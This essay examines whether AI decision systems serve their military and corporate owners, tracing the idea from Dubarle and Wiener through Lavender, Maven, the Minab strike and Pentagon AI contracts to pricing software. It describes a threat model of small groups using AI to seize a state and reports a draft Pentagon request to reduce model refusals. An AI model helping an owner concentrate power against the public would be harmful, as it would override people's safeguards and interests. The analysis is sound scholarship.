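# Intelligent machines as instruments of their military and corporate owners

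## What is the claim, and where did it come from?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that builds machines to do work people otherwise do with their minds, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or planning a route. Much of the discussion of its dangers concerns machines that make grave mistakes or escape human control. Another concern, older than the term "artificial intelligence", is that the machines might work well and do exactly what a small number of commanders want.

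This concern is modeled on the decision systems that armies and corporations already run. These are arrangements of people, rules and software that turn information into decisions, such as which target to strike or what price to charge. Each has an owner, meaning a person or small group with the final say over what the makers build and what the operators tell it to do. A general who commands a leased targeting system is its owner in this sense, even without legal title. The claim is that advanced AI may turn out to be a far stronger version of these systems. Such owner-directed AI would advance its owner's aims and have no built-in regard for anyone else's.

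### Four steps

Stated whole, the claim is hard to test. It comes apart into four steps, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

1. *Those who pay for AI set its aims.* Advanced systems are expensive, and whoever meets the cost decides what they are for. This step fails if lawmakers, customers or the engineers themselves have an equal hand in the decision.
2. *Engineers can make the machine obey those people.* This step fails if the aims that come out of development differ from the aims that went in, or if a machine capable enough to be worth having is too capable to command.
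3. *Obedience frees the owners from people they now need.* A ruler needs soldiers and a company needs staff, and such people can refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper. This step fails if the machines need as many willing hands as they replace, or if owners go on depending on voters, suppliers and allies.
4. *The harm is very large.* Here the answers run from a political wrong that history has seen many times to a disaster on the scale of human extinction.

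The full claim is true only if all four steps are. If a reader gives each step a 70 percent chance of being true, assuming the earlier steps are true, the full claim has a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about one in four. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why someone can find every step plausible and still doubt the conclusion.

The first two steps describe a good deal of ordinary commercial and military software, which can do harm even if the other steps don't hold. A pricing program that overcharges tenants for a landlord's benefit harms them whether or not the landlord still needs a caretaker. Disproving the fourth step therefore doesn't show that such software is harmless.

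### One purpose and one beneficiary

The number of purposes a thing has is separate from the number of people it benefits. A smoke alarm detects only smoke, but it wakes the lodger as well as the landlord. A private secretary does many different tasks, all for one employer. A slot machine is narrow in both purpose and beneficiary, while a public library is broad in both.

A machine can be narrow in the aims it pursues or in the people it serves. The two are easy to confuse because a missile's guidance computer is narrow in both ways, but they call for different remedies. If a machine pursues one aim at the expense of everything else, its designers can give it more aims to balance. That does nothing for people the machine was never meant to serve. An AI system that can draft contracts, write software and plan a political campaign is called general-purpose because of the range of its tasks,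 but it may do all of them for one person.

### Dubarle's machine for governing

The idea entered public debate through a book review. In October 1948 the American mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, which gave its name to a new science of control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* ran a long review of it by Dominique Dubarle, headlined "Towards the machine for governing". *DUBARLE Dominique*, an entry by the French foresight centre Futuribles, records that he was a Dominican friar trained in mathematical logic. Pièces et main d'œuvre, a French group hostile to the computerisation of society, reprinted his French text in *Règne machinal* (2021).

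Dubarle began with machines that existed or seemed close: calculators, document sorters, a machine to run a postal bank, chess-playing machines, and the predictors that aimed anti-aircraft guns. All of them, he observed, gather information and process it to produce knowledge or a decision. He then asked whether the same could hold for a state.

A machine might collect figures on production and markets and work out how the situation would probably develop. Human affairs yield only probabilities, but the anti-aircraft predictor already works with these when it estimates where a pilot who knows he is under fire will be some moments later. A machine can also choose the best course, at least within limits, as the chess machine shows. And government resembles a game as defined by the mathematician John von Neumann, whose theory of games studies players whose results depend on one another's choices.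 A state with such a machine would be the best-informed player in every game and the only one able to co-ordinate all the games. Just by playing, without violence, it could then offer every other player a choice between almost immediate ruin and co-operation with the plan.

Most English readers know this passage from Wiener's translation, which blurs one phrase. Dubarle's machine works from the average psychology of human beings and from "des mesures qu'il est possible de prendre", which most naturally means the steps a government can take. Wiener translated this as quantities that one can measure. Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, a study of the article and its reception, also reads the machine as including the effects of policy. The difference matters because a machine that forecasts the effects of the steps open to a government is an instrument of whoever takes those steps.

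Dubarle did not expect such a machine soon, because human games have incomplete rules that shift as people react to the results. The Gallup poll had just failed to predict President Truman's re-election. He saw only two conditions under which prediction could become stable. Either the mass of players stays unaware, and skilled players exploit this and perhaps try to prolong it, or the mass agrees to leave the decisions to one or a few leaders with arbitrary privileges. In both cases a small group would hold power alongside the machine. Dubarle feared a world state in which the statistical happiness of the masses would depend on deliberate injustice.

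Dubarle's text only partly supports reading it as a warning about owners. Triclot reads it as a dystopia of technocracy, a world wholly administered by calculation, and much of the text supports him, since Dubarle never said who would build the machine or on whose orders. But the two conditions suggest a concern with owners, because they describe a relation between a few people who know the game and many who do not, rather than facts about computing. Dubarle's alarm did not last. Triclot reports that by September 1950, writing in the review *Esprit*, he judged that the means for scientific government had hardly begun to exist and that there was plenty of time to think about it.

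### Wiener's answer

Wiener took the article more seriously than its author eventually did. Dubarle's example was an anti-aircraft device, and Wiener had spent the war on the mathematics of anti-aircraft fire. He refused all military work afterwards. In *Cybernetics* itself, he wrote briefly of "the incidental contribution we are making to the concentration of power". He hoped that a better understanding of society might outweigh it, but called that hope very slight.

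Wiener made the fuller argument two years later in *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), a popular account of his science and its social effects. The book discusses chess-playing machines before turning to Dubarle. Claude Shannon of the Bell Telephone Laboratories had proposed a machine that would look two moves ahead, look further when the position was unstable, and score the outcome by material, mutual protection and control of the board. Shannon also suggested that such a machine might be a first step towards one that evaluates military situations and picks the best move. Wiener thought this an imminent danger because officials in Washington were already studying game theory.

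He then quoted Dubarle at length and disagreed with him about where the danger lay. He thought the real danger was that "a human being or a block of human beings" might use machines for governing to increase their control over everyone else. The machines were far too crude to take control of humanity by themselves. He added that political leaders might also govern without machines, using techniques as narrow and as indifferent to human possibility as if an engineer had designed them. On his account, both sides in the Cold War were already doing this to some extent. Their machine for governing consisted of a mechanical technique, borrowed from game theory, and a machine-like group of men who made policy with it.

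Wiener's 1950 argument is the first clear statement of the claim about owners, but it depends on the limits of machines at the time. He said that the machine's inability to deal with the range of human behaviour had saved people "so far" from its domination. If machines overcome that inability, he loses his reason for discounting a machine that rules on its own account. But the same limitation also restricted what a machine could do for an owner. Better machines therefore make both dangers more serious, and Wiener's 1950 ranking cannot establish which is greater later.

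The original edition was blunter than Wiener's 1954 revision, the text most people now read. The original's stated purpose was partly to warn against "a purely selfish exploitation" of the new machines. It attacked organisations in which all orders come from above and none return, an ideal that Wiener attributed to many fascists and to strong men in business and government. Steve Heims, who introduced a 1989 reprint of the revision, found it more philosophical and less political, and missed the bluntness of the first edition. He was not surprised that a publisher would prefer another focus in the McCarthy years, when American officials were hunting for communists.

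In one passage of the revised text, Wiener went further than in the reply to Dubarle. He argued that when an organisation uses people as "cogs and levers and rods", it matters little that the parts are flesh and blood. He counted armies, corporations, government bureaus and large laboratories as machines too, and thought a society that lets them make its decisions takes the same risk as one that leaves its decisions to metal machines.

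The remark treats owner-directed decision systems as old and familiar, so the claim doesn't have to rest on prophecy. But it also raises a problem for anyone who expects a catastrophe. People have lived with armies and corporations for centuries, often badly, and survived. If AI is to be worse, it must add something that these older systems lacked. Wiener's comparison doesn't help much to identify what that is, because it treats human and steel cogs as equivalent. Unlike steel cogs, people can refuse to do their part, and the third step of the claim depends on that difference.

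### Weizenbaum, Hibbard and after

In the 1963 preface to *God and Golem, Inc.*, his last book on the subject, Wiener wrote that he retained the ideas of *The Human Use of Human Beings* and wished to develop them. The next important version of the claim came from Joseph Weizenbaum, who was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Wiener had taught. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, an early program that imitated conversation, and the trust people placed in it disturbed him. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that computers ought not to make some decisions, even if they can, because those decisions call for judgement and calculation is no substitute.

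That objection applies no matter who owns the machine, but Weizenbaum also asked who was paying for the research. The Pentagon was funding work on speech recognition, and he thought it would probably be used to control weapons by voice and to make eavesdropping on conversations easier. He also recalled that Pentagon computers had turned true reports of secret bombing raids on Cambodia into false ones. Those computers did what their programmers intended, so more reliable machines would have carried out the deception more reliably.

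The phrase "machine for governing" stayed in use in France after its inventor had lost interest in it. Lucien Kalfon, a graduate of the national school for civil servants, took it up in *Le Monde* in October 1980, in an article that Pièces et main d'œuvre reprint beside Dubarle's. By Kalfon's count, the average French citizen appeared in two hundred files. He wrote that machines for governing make their holders more effective without making them wiser, and that officials who hide behind a machine's answers are giving up a freedom they still have. Kalfon was describing record-keeping rather than thinking machines, so the worry about owners can arise without advanced AI.

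Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, moved the argument from the computers of his day to machines far more intelligent than any human. *Super-intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2001), a magazine column summarising his draft book, argued that machines need values in order to learn, since values reward some behaviour and discourage the rest. Hibbard argued that rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people, could not replace values, because rules are ambiguous and a superintelligent machine would find the loopholes. He wanted designers to build in an unconditional love of all humans, with no values in the machine's own interest, and wanted the law to require it. The finished book, *Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2002), has one chapter on public policy for information technology and another on public education and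 control.

Hibbard argues that intelligent machines would upset the balance of power among people, as earlier inventions had not, because they would end the rough equality of human intelligence. The highest human IQ on record is about 200, only twice the average, whereas the largest computer of 2001 had perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 times the power of an average one. If minds came to differ as much as computers do, people with ordinary brains would be at the mercy of the rest. *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines* (Hibbard, 2005) sets this out as a theory of the social contract. It holds that ethics has evolved gradually towards human equality, that intelligent machines threaten to reverse this trend by ending the rough equality of intelligence, and that only a broad political movement to regulate the machines' motives can preserve the trend.

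This gives a reason to think the new instrument is different in kind, which Wiener's comparison with armies and corporations did not. The reason is not conclusive, because pharaohs and shipping magnates had far more power than people who were just as intelligent. Equal intelligence has never guaranteed equal power, so it is unclear how much protection people would lose if that equality ended. The dangerous person in the 2001 column is a selfish human whose mind has moved into a machine, while today's claim concerns someone who stays outside and gives the orders. Hibbard's rule still applies to that person, because a company that trains a machine to increase its profits, or an army that trains one to win, is putting its own interest in place of everyone's.

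The current version of the claim combines what Wiener said about owners with what Hibbard said about machines, and emphasizes the third step more than either did. For example, *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, considers how a small group might use AI in place of human supporters to seize a state.

### Criminals, and aims that nobody chose

Two similar warnings need separate treatment. The first is about criminals. A fraudster who has a chatbot write convincing letters, or a terrorist who asks it for help with a weapon, is using the system in a way that its owner did not intend and probably forbids. The usual remedies are to limit access and to build machines that refuse certain requests. These measures don't restrain the owner, who controls them, and some of them strengthen the owner's control. An owner may also use a machine against the public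 without breaking any law. The distinction is less clear when an official uses a government system to overthrow the constitution, because he is then both an owner and a criminal.

The other warning is that machines will pursue aims nobody chose. Wiener also gave this warning, within a few pages of his reply to Dubarle. He recalled W. W. Jacobs's story *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as consolation for his son's death at the factory. Wiener wrote that a machine that cannot learn will be just as literal, and that one that can learn will not necessarily decide as people would have, or in ways they would accept. He thought part of the difficulty was whether designers build in a preference, which leaves other behaviour possible, or a constraint, which rules it out. If a chess machine that learns does not have the rules of chess as constraints, it may turn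 without notice into a machine for some other task.

Researchers now call this problem alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims that someone intends. A misaligned system pursues aims its makers did not intend. A system's principal is the person or organization it acts for and takes instructions from. If a landlord uses an AI system to answer tenants' complaints, the landlord is the principal and the tenants are not. A system's principal and owner can be different. Someone who hires an AI assistant for an afternoon is its principal, but the company that owns it keeps the final say over what it will do.

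Writers disagree about which danger deserves attention first. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter on military AI, Filler (2026) complains that debate swings between fear of runaway machines and confidence that faster processing can turn war into an optimisation problem. Filler regards both as distractions from a more immediate danger, and opens with Admiral Hyman Rickover's 1961 remark that a person who delegates responsibility still has it. Wiener saw no need to choose between dangers, because he thought a man who throws his responsibility onto a machine is reckless whether the machine misreads his wishes or carries them out.

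The two dangers differ in what counts as success. Alignment, as defined, requires that someone's aims prevail but does not specify whose. An aligned paw would have kept the father in Jacobs's story safe, but his neighbours would have been safe only if he wished them well. Research that makes machines follow their principals more faithfully therefore reduces the danger of aims nobody chose, but also helps make the second step of the claim about owners true.

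## Whose purposes do military decision systems serve?

Armies were using machines to aim at targets before anyone spoke of artificial intelligence. This long record makes military systems a good test of the claim's first step, that those who pay for a system set its aims. They are also a hard case for the claim, because the commander who has the final say over a targeting system on the day of an attack must, in a democracy, answer to laws, courts and an elected government.

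### From sensor to strike

A targeting system turns observations into attacks through a sequence of steps that US officers call the "kill chain". The sequence is much the same across armies, though the details differ.

1. *Sensors.* Satellites, drones, radars and telephone intercepts supply pictures, positions and conversations.
2. *Data fusion.* Software combines these reports. It may match a truck in a drone video with a radio signal from the same road and treat them as one object.
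3. *A ranked list.* Analysts or software compare the objects with a description of what counts as a target, and put the matches in order of priority.
4. *Human approval.* Intelligence specialists check an entry, lawyers consider whether an attack would be lawful, and a commander accepts or rejects it.
5. *Strike.* The commander assigns an aircraft, a missile or a gun crew.
6. *Assessment.* Analysts compare the result with what the commander wanted, and the target may go back on the list.

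People decide most of what the system is for before an officer is asked to approve anything. Before the search begins, a commander states what the campaign should achieve, and staff turn this into definitions of a target and rules for ranking. The officer who gives approval at the fourth step chooses only among the results.

Changing the rule that ranks targets can change which one comes first, as an invented example shows. Suppose staff score each target by its military value times the probability that the identification is right, minus a penalty for each civilian likely to die. A missile launcher in an empty field has a value of 10 and a 90 percent identification, so it scores 9. An enemy commander at home has a value of 20 and an 80 percent identification, but ten civilians are likely to die with him, so he scores 16 minus ten penalties. With a penalty of 1 point he scores 6, and the launcher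 comes first. With a penalty of 0.1 he scores 15, and his home comes first. The sensors and the approving officer are the same in both cases. Armies more often set a ceiling on expected civilian deaths than a penalty, but raising or lowering a ceiling also changes which targets the officer is asked to approve.

### SAGE

The first large computer network for this work was the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, or SAGE. The US Air Force built it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and IBM in the 1950s to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Radar stations sent their readings over telephone lines to more than twenty direction centres, the first of which opened in 1958. A computer in each centre merged the readings into tracks on a screen. Operators compared the tracks with the flight plans of known aircraft, picked out the unexplained ones with a light gun, and assigned fighters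 or missiles to them. The computer then worked out the course to the bomber and could send steering instructions directly to the autopilots of some fighters.

Before anyone wrote the software for SAGE, the Air Force had decided that its purpose was to stop bombers. The system was meant to benefit everyone living under the flight paths, so it did not serve only a few people even though it had a single purpose.

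SAGE was designed to stop bombers and could do nothing against missiles. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957, almost a year before the first SAGE centre opened. The Air Force finished the network anyway and ran it until the early 1980s. Bombers were still a real threat, but the network survived partly because it suited the people who ran and supplied it. The Air Force was competing with the Army, which offered its Nike missiles for the same job, and the contractors had large orders to protect.

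### Counting hamlets and bodies

In Vietnam, the problem was the assessment step. The United States wanted South Vietnamese villagers to side with their government, but no instrument could measure whether they did. In 1967 American officials introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System, in which US district advisers graded some 12,000 hamlets each month from A to E on eighteen indicators of security and development. A computer turned the grades into a single figure, the share of the population living in relative security.

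By late 1967 officials announced that this share had reached about two-thirds. Weeks later, in the Tet offensive of January 1968, communist forces attacked more than a hundred towns and cities. The advisers' superiors wanted to see progress, and a hamlet could earn a good grade because the guerrillas there were lying low. The national figure also rose when villagers fled the bombing for government-held towns, although being bombed out of their homes gave them little reason to support the government.

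The system's managers saw part of the problem, and in 1970 they revised the system so that advisers answered factual questions and a computer calculated the grades using weights the advisers did not know. Political scientists have since used the data to trace who controlled which villages, so the figures did measure something, but it was a mistake to treat them as the purpose of the war.

The body count did more damage. General William Westmoreland, the US commander in Vietnam until 1968, hoped to kill enemy soldiers faster than the other side could replace them. Units therefore reported how many they had killed, and officers' careers came to depend on the totals. In Operation Speedy Express, in the Mekong Delta in 1968 and 1969, the 9th Infantry Division reported 10,899 enemy dead and 748 captured weapons, about fifteen bodies for every weapon. The Army's inspector general later estimated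 in a secret report that the operation had caused 5,000 to 7,000 civilian casualties.

This history counts against the simple claim that military decision systems serve their owners' purposes. The president, the defense secretary and the commanding general wanted to win the war, but they chose figures that led them to reward their subordinates for something else. Owners can set a system's aim and still not achieve it. That failure did not make civilians in the delta any safer.

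### Lavender

In SAGE the computer mostly tracked and intercepted aircraft that operators had picked out, and in Vietnam it added up what advisers had reported. In newer systems, software draws up the list of targets. The best-known account of one is *‘Lavender’*, an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham that +972 Magazine published in April 2024, based on anonymous testimony from Israeli intelligence officers. They described a program, Lavender, that marks suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad as potential bombing targets. They said that in the first weeks of the war in Gaza the army relied on it almost completely, and that it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians.

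Officers had blanket approval to adopt the lists, with no duty to examine the intelligence behind them. One source, in a passage reprinted by Longreads (2024), said that staff normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, enough to make sure that the person was male. At that pace, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Staff worked this way even though the army knew that the program was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) gives the same figure. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly.

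The sources also described two companion systems, according to The Conversation. Habsora, or "the Gospel", picks out buildings to bomb. "Where's Daddy?" alerts the army when a targeted man comes home, often to his family. Nordot reports that, according to the sources, the army accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a low-ranking member and as many as 100 in an attack on a commander.

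The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called the software a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that its analysts must independently verify that each target is lawful. Nover observes that the army did not deny that Lavender exists. Much of the dispute is therefore about what officers did with the output, since even a database can function as a kill list if people stop checking it. Examining the software alone cannot settle that question.

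Later evidence supports part of the account. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that the army's command had issued an order on 7 October 2023 allowing mid-ranking officers to endanger up to twenty civilians in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said they were lawful. In 2023 it had described Habsora on its website as a way to produce targets quickly. But the figures of 20 seconds, 10 percent and 37,000 still come only from anonymous sources, and no outside body is known to have examined the program or its logs.

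If the sources are right, Lavender is a clear example of the first step. Commanders chose to include low-ranking men, decided how many bystanders could die with them, and told officers they could skip the check. The program also made errors, at a rate the army had accepted in advance.

### Maven in 2026

The most widely used publicly known system is the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir makes for the US military. Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* traces it to a 2017 project to search drone video by computer. Google was the first technology partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over.

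Maven now draws on more than 150 data sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Its software puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and no-strike zones. Another component proposes which weapon to use against each target. Maven therefore covers the second and third steps of the chain and prepares the fifth.

The number of Maven users has grown quickly. *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024) described a contract for thousands of users at five commands. In September 2026 James Mazol, a senior defense official, said the total had grown from about 50,000 in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware reported only "more than 20,000 active users" in an article on a March Pentagon memo, so Mazol may have been counting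 accounts rather than regular users.

In that memo, deputy defense secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September. This status brings stable, long-term funding, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report. The Pentagon had already raised the ceiling of Palantir's contract from $480 million in 2024 to $1.3 billion in 2025. Vincent's *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened accounts to authorised staff at every level from 1 October 2026. Harper's *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard also plans to adopt Maven.

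Much of this use is for work other than choosing targets. The military command that moves troops and cargo built about 33 small applications in Maven during the first two weeks of the 2026 war with Iran. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* describes one that summarises the previous day's aircraft and cargo movements in about 15 seconds, a job that used to take four or five hours of staff time. The figures come from a single official, and nobody has verified them independently. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems.

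US forces used Maven in the evacuation of Kabul in 2021 and to pass target coordinates to Ukraine in 2022. Its largest reported use is in the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day. The figure, which he presented as a success, measures output. Like the body count, it does not show how many of the targets were the right ones or what hitting them achieved.

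### The case for speed and precision

Officers have good reasons to want such a system. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, so a target list that takes hours to prepare may be useless. SAGE was built to meet the same need for speed. Maven also saves a lot of labour. According to Tom's Hardware, about 20 people in one Army corps matched the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and the head of the agency then overseeing Maven said it could generate 1,000 recommendations an hour.

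One argument for these systems is that they make strikes more precise, because many errors come from scattered information. An officer searching ten separate systems may miss the one that shows a hospital, and a single map showing friendly troops and no-strike zones makes that mistake harder to make. Palantir adds that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve every target. Defenders can also argue that without such systems, bombing may still happen, but slowly and with poor information.

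All of this is plausible, though the figures come from officials and a company with an interest in the system. But precision can mean hitting the point aimed at or choosing the right point to aim at, and better missiles improve only the first. A commander can also use the time saved by working faster either to check each target or to attack more of them, and the software does not determine which.

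### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles struck an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account, the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), draws on anonymous officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation.

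The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound, and the targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images showed walls separating it from the base by 2017 and play markings on the ground by 2018. An intelligence analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Staff entered the old classification into Maven along with the other candidate targets, and the school was among the recommended targets for the first day.

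People might still have caught the error, but the administration had demanded an overwhelming attack, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Work on target lists that had once taken hours took staff several minutes in Maven. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the operation, expected the software to flag outdated information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software failed.

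Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had dismantled most of another safeguard, the units that worked to reduce civilian harm, cutting their staff by about 90 percent. Central Command's own team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody on it reviewed the school. Such a review was customary but not required, and the officials could not tell whether it would have saved the children.

The strike weakens the defenders' case in that each missile hit its intended target and the command used the time it had saved on more targets. But it also supports their case, because bad data and a rushed schedule would have been dangerous without AI too, and the record that might have saved the school was in a separate system, a problem that data fusion is supposed to solve. Palantir has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work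 said it had already caught some anomalies.

Hegseth and his commanders decided how many targets the first day required and how many people would look for civilians. Nobody has suggested that they wanted to hit a school, but an owner's priorities can shape a system's mistakes as well as its successes.

### Language models and their contracts

Maven's image recognition finds objects in pictures. Armed forces have now added large language models, which are trained on large amounts of text and can summarise reports, answer questions and write software. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that US forces had used one of them, Claude, in the January raid that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. Claude's role in the raid has not been publicly established, and its maker, Anthropic, would not say whether the model had been used in any particular operation.

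A supplier can hardly share control over a system if it does not know how its customer uses it. *A Guide to the Pentagon’s Dance With Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) explains that Claude reached classified military networks because Anthropic had agreed to combine it with Palantir's software. Reuters found that Maven used Claude. In March the Wall Street Journal reported that Central Command was also using Claude in the bombardment of Iran, including for "target identification". When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether his company's tools had played a part in the Minab strike, he said he did not know.

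In July 2025, the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). The written terms are now partly public because The Intercept, which is separately suing OpenAI over copyright, went to court for the records and obtained more than 400 heavily redacted pages. Its article *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes deals that go well beyond selling software.

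The four companies agreed to build prototypes to improve "military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The Pentagon could brief them on its missions and plans, and they would comment on its AI strategy and forecast the risks of their own products. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, objected that this lets companies with a financial interest judge the dangers. A February 2026 amendment also provides for OpenAI to place its engineers inside the military, including in combatant commands.

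Under these terms, the suppliers help to decide what the military should want, rather than just filling its orders. They also claim to set limits. OpenAI says its signed agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. Outsiders cannot check how these limits are enforced, because the Pentagon blacked out the amendment's entire section on "System Oversight". The documents released for Google and xAI contain no such section.

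In two of the documents, the Pentagon asked OpenAI to minimise how often its model refuses military requests. Both parties said that these were drafts released by mistake and that the final contract has no such provision. Even as a draft, the request shows that a military customer may want refusals removed. A model that declines some orders has a little regard for other people built into it, whereas Maven's users have to supply that regard themselves.

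A company's power to insist on limits also depends on its rivals. Anthropic refused to extend its work without contractual bans on domestic spying and autonomous weapons, and its three competitors quickly signed. By May the Pentagon had agreements with seven firms, and SiliconANGLE's *Pentagon inks AI procurement deals with seven companies, leaves out Anthropic* (2026) reports that more than 1.3 million Pentagon personnel had started using the department's internal AI portal. With that many suppliers, one company's refusal may have less effect on what a system does than on which company builds it.

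### Who has the final say?

The Marine Corps describes Maven as government-owned and contractor-operated. That settles who holds legal title, but not who owns the system in the sense used here. The defense secretary and the commanders below him usually have the final say, under the president. But Maven does not simply serve a few people, because Congress supplies the money and can attach conditions, courts can overrule the department, and the laws of war bind everyone in the chain of command.

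A no-strike zone protects a school only if someone has entered the school on the map. Protecting civilians therefore depends mostly on the people and rules around the software, and a defense secretary can remove many of those without changing the code. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) quotes an impeachment resolution in which Representative Thomas Massie accused Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth of trying to repeal civilian protections that Congress had required and of removing the most senior military lawyers. These are a political opponent's charges, though the officials who described the Minab inquiry support the claim that the civilian-harm teams were cut.

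Outside oversight is weakest where it depends on information that the command holds. The Minab investigation was nearly complete for months, but advisers to Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Both houses of Congress drafted provisions to force its release. In November, with the opposition about to take control of Congress, President Trump ordered all federal contractors to consult the White House before answering congressional inquiries and to withhold whatever it considers privileged. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump orders federal contractors to check with White House* (2026) reports that companies that disobey may lose their contracts. The White House says it is protecting a privilege that presidents of both parties have used. But the order also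 gives contractors that operate military decision systems, who are some of the best witnesses to how those systems are used, a financial reason to keep quiet.

Courts and voters still check the government's power. A federal judge overturned its ban on Anthropic in August, a lawsuit revealed the contracts, and voters have given the president's opponents control of Congress. Owners therefore only partly direct military systems in the United States, and they have more control during an operation than in the years after it, when the checks take effect. That delay matters a great deal when a force can strike 1,000 targets in a day.

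Elections also protect only those who can vote in them. The families in Minab had no say in who commanded the missiles, and neither did the Palestinians on Lavender's list. United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the Minab strike was a war crime, but they cannot dismiss a commander or withhold his budget. Even a command that answers fully to its own public may owe the people it targets nothing beyond the laws of war, and the command's own lawyers apply those laws before a strike.

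## Whose purposes do corporate decision systems serve?

How far a company's decision systems take account of its customers and workers depends a good deal on how easily those people can leave. Customers have no vote over who runs the company, just as the people an army attacks cannot vote out its commanders. But customers can often take their money elsewhere, and workers can look for another job.

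The owner of such a system, in the sense used here, is usually a chief executive and a board, though a founder who holds most of the voting shares may have the final say alone. The profit goes to shareholders, who can number in the millions because pension funds hold so many shares. But software that earns money for millions of savers may still set prices without regard for the customers who pay them.

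### What an objective function counts

Many decision systems maximise a number. The formula for that number is the objective function, which *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) defines as the mathematical specification of what a system is meant to optimise or achieve. A pricing program, for example, estimates the result of each possible price, applies the formula to it and picks the price with the highest number. A factor missing from the formula affects the choice only if it changes something that is included.

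Suppose a company runs the only ferry to an island, and a program sets the fare. Ten people want to cross. The keenest would pay up to £10, the next £9, and so on down to £1. Each passenger costs the company £1. The objective function is:

profit = (fare − £1) × number of passengers

| Fare | Passengers | Company's profit | Passengers' gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| £4 | 7 | £21 | £21 |
| £5 | 6 | £24 | £15 |
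| £6 | 5 | £25 | £10 |
| £7 | 4 | £24 | £6 |

The last column totals the difference between the most each traveller would have paid and the fare. The program sets the fare at £6, which leaves the company £4 better off than a fare of £4 would. The seven people who would have crossed at £4 are £11 worse off in total, and two of them stay at home.

The formula has no term for that £11, but the company could add one. If the program counted a quarter of the passengers' gain along with the profit, £5 would score 27.75 and £6 would score 27.50, so it would choose the £5 fare. Someone has to choose the weight, as with the penalty for civilian deaths in a target list. The passengers' gain is also hard to measure, because the company's records show who bought a ticket but not who stayed at home, or what anyone would have been willing to pay.

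Now suppose a second ferry starts sailing at £5. The first company's formula stays the same, but its best fare falls because it would lose its passengers at £6. Competition can lead a program to make decisions that benefit customers even when its formula gives their interests no weight.

The ferry program has no engineering fault. LaCroix separates three sources of trouble: the formula may miss the real goal, the people in charge may be unable to see what the system is doing, or the system may serve one group at another's expense. Fixing one doesn't fix the others, and the ferry program has only the third, which can arise without malice. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, lists corporate indifference, in which companies accept known risks when profits are at stake, among the conditions that make every other AI risk worse.

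### When rivals use pricing software

Competition protects the ferry's passengers only if the second company keeps trying to undercut the first. Petrol stations in Germany show what can happen when neighbouring competitors let software set their prices. Such software became widely available there in 2017, and *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) measured its effect on margins, the gap between what a station charges and what it pays for fuel.

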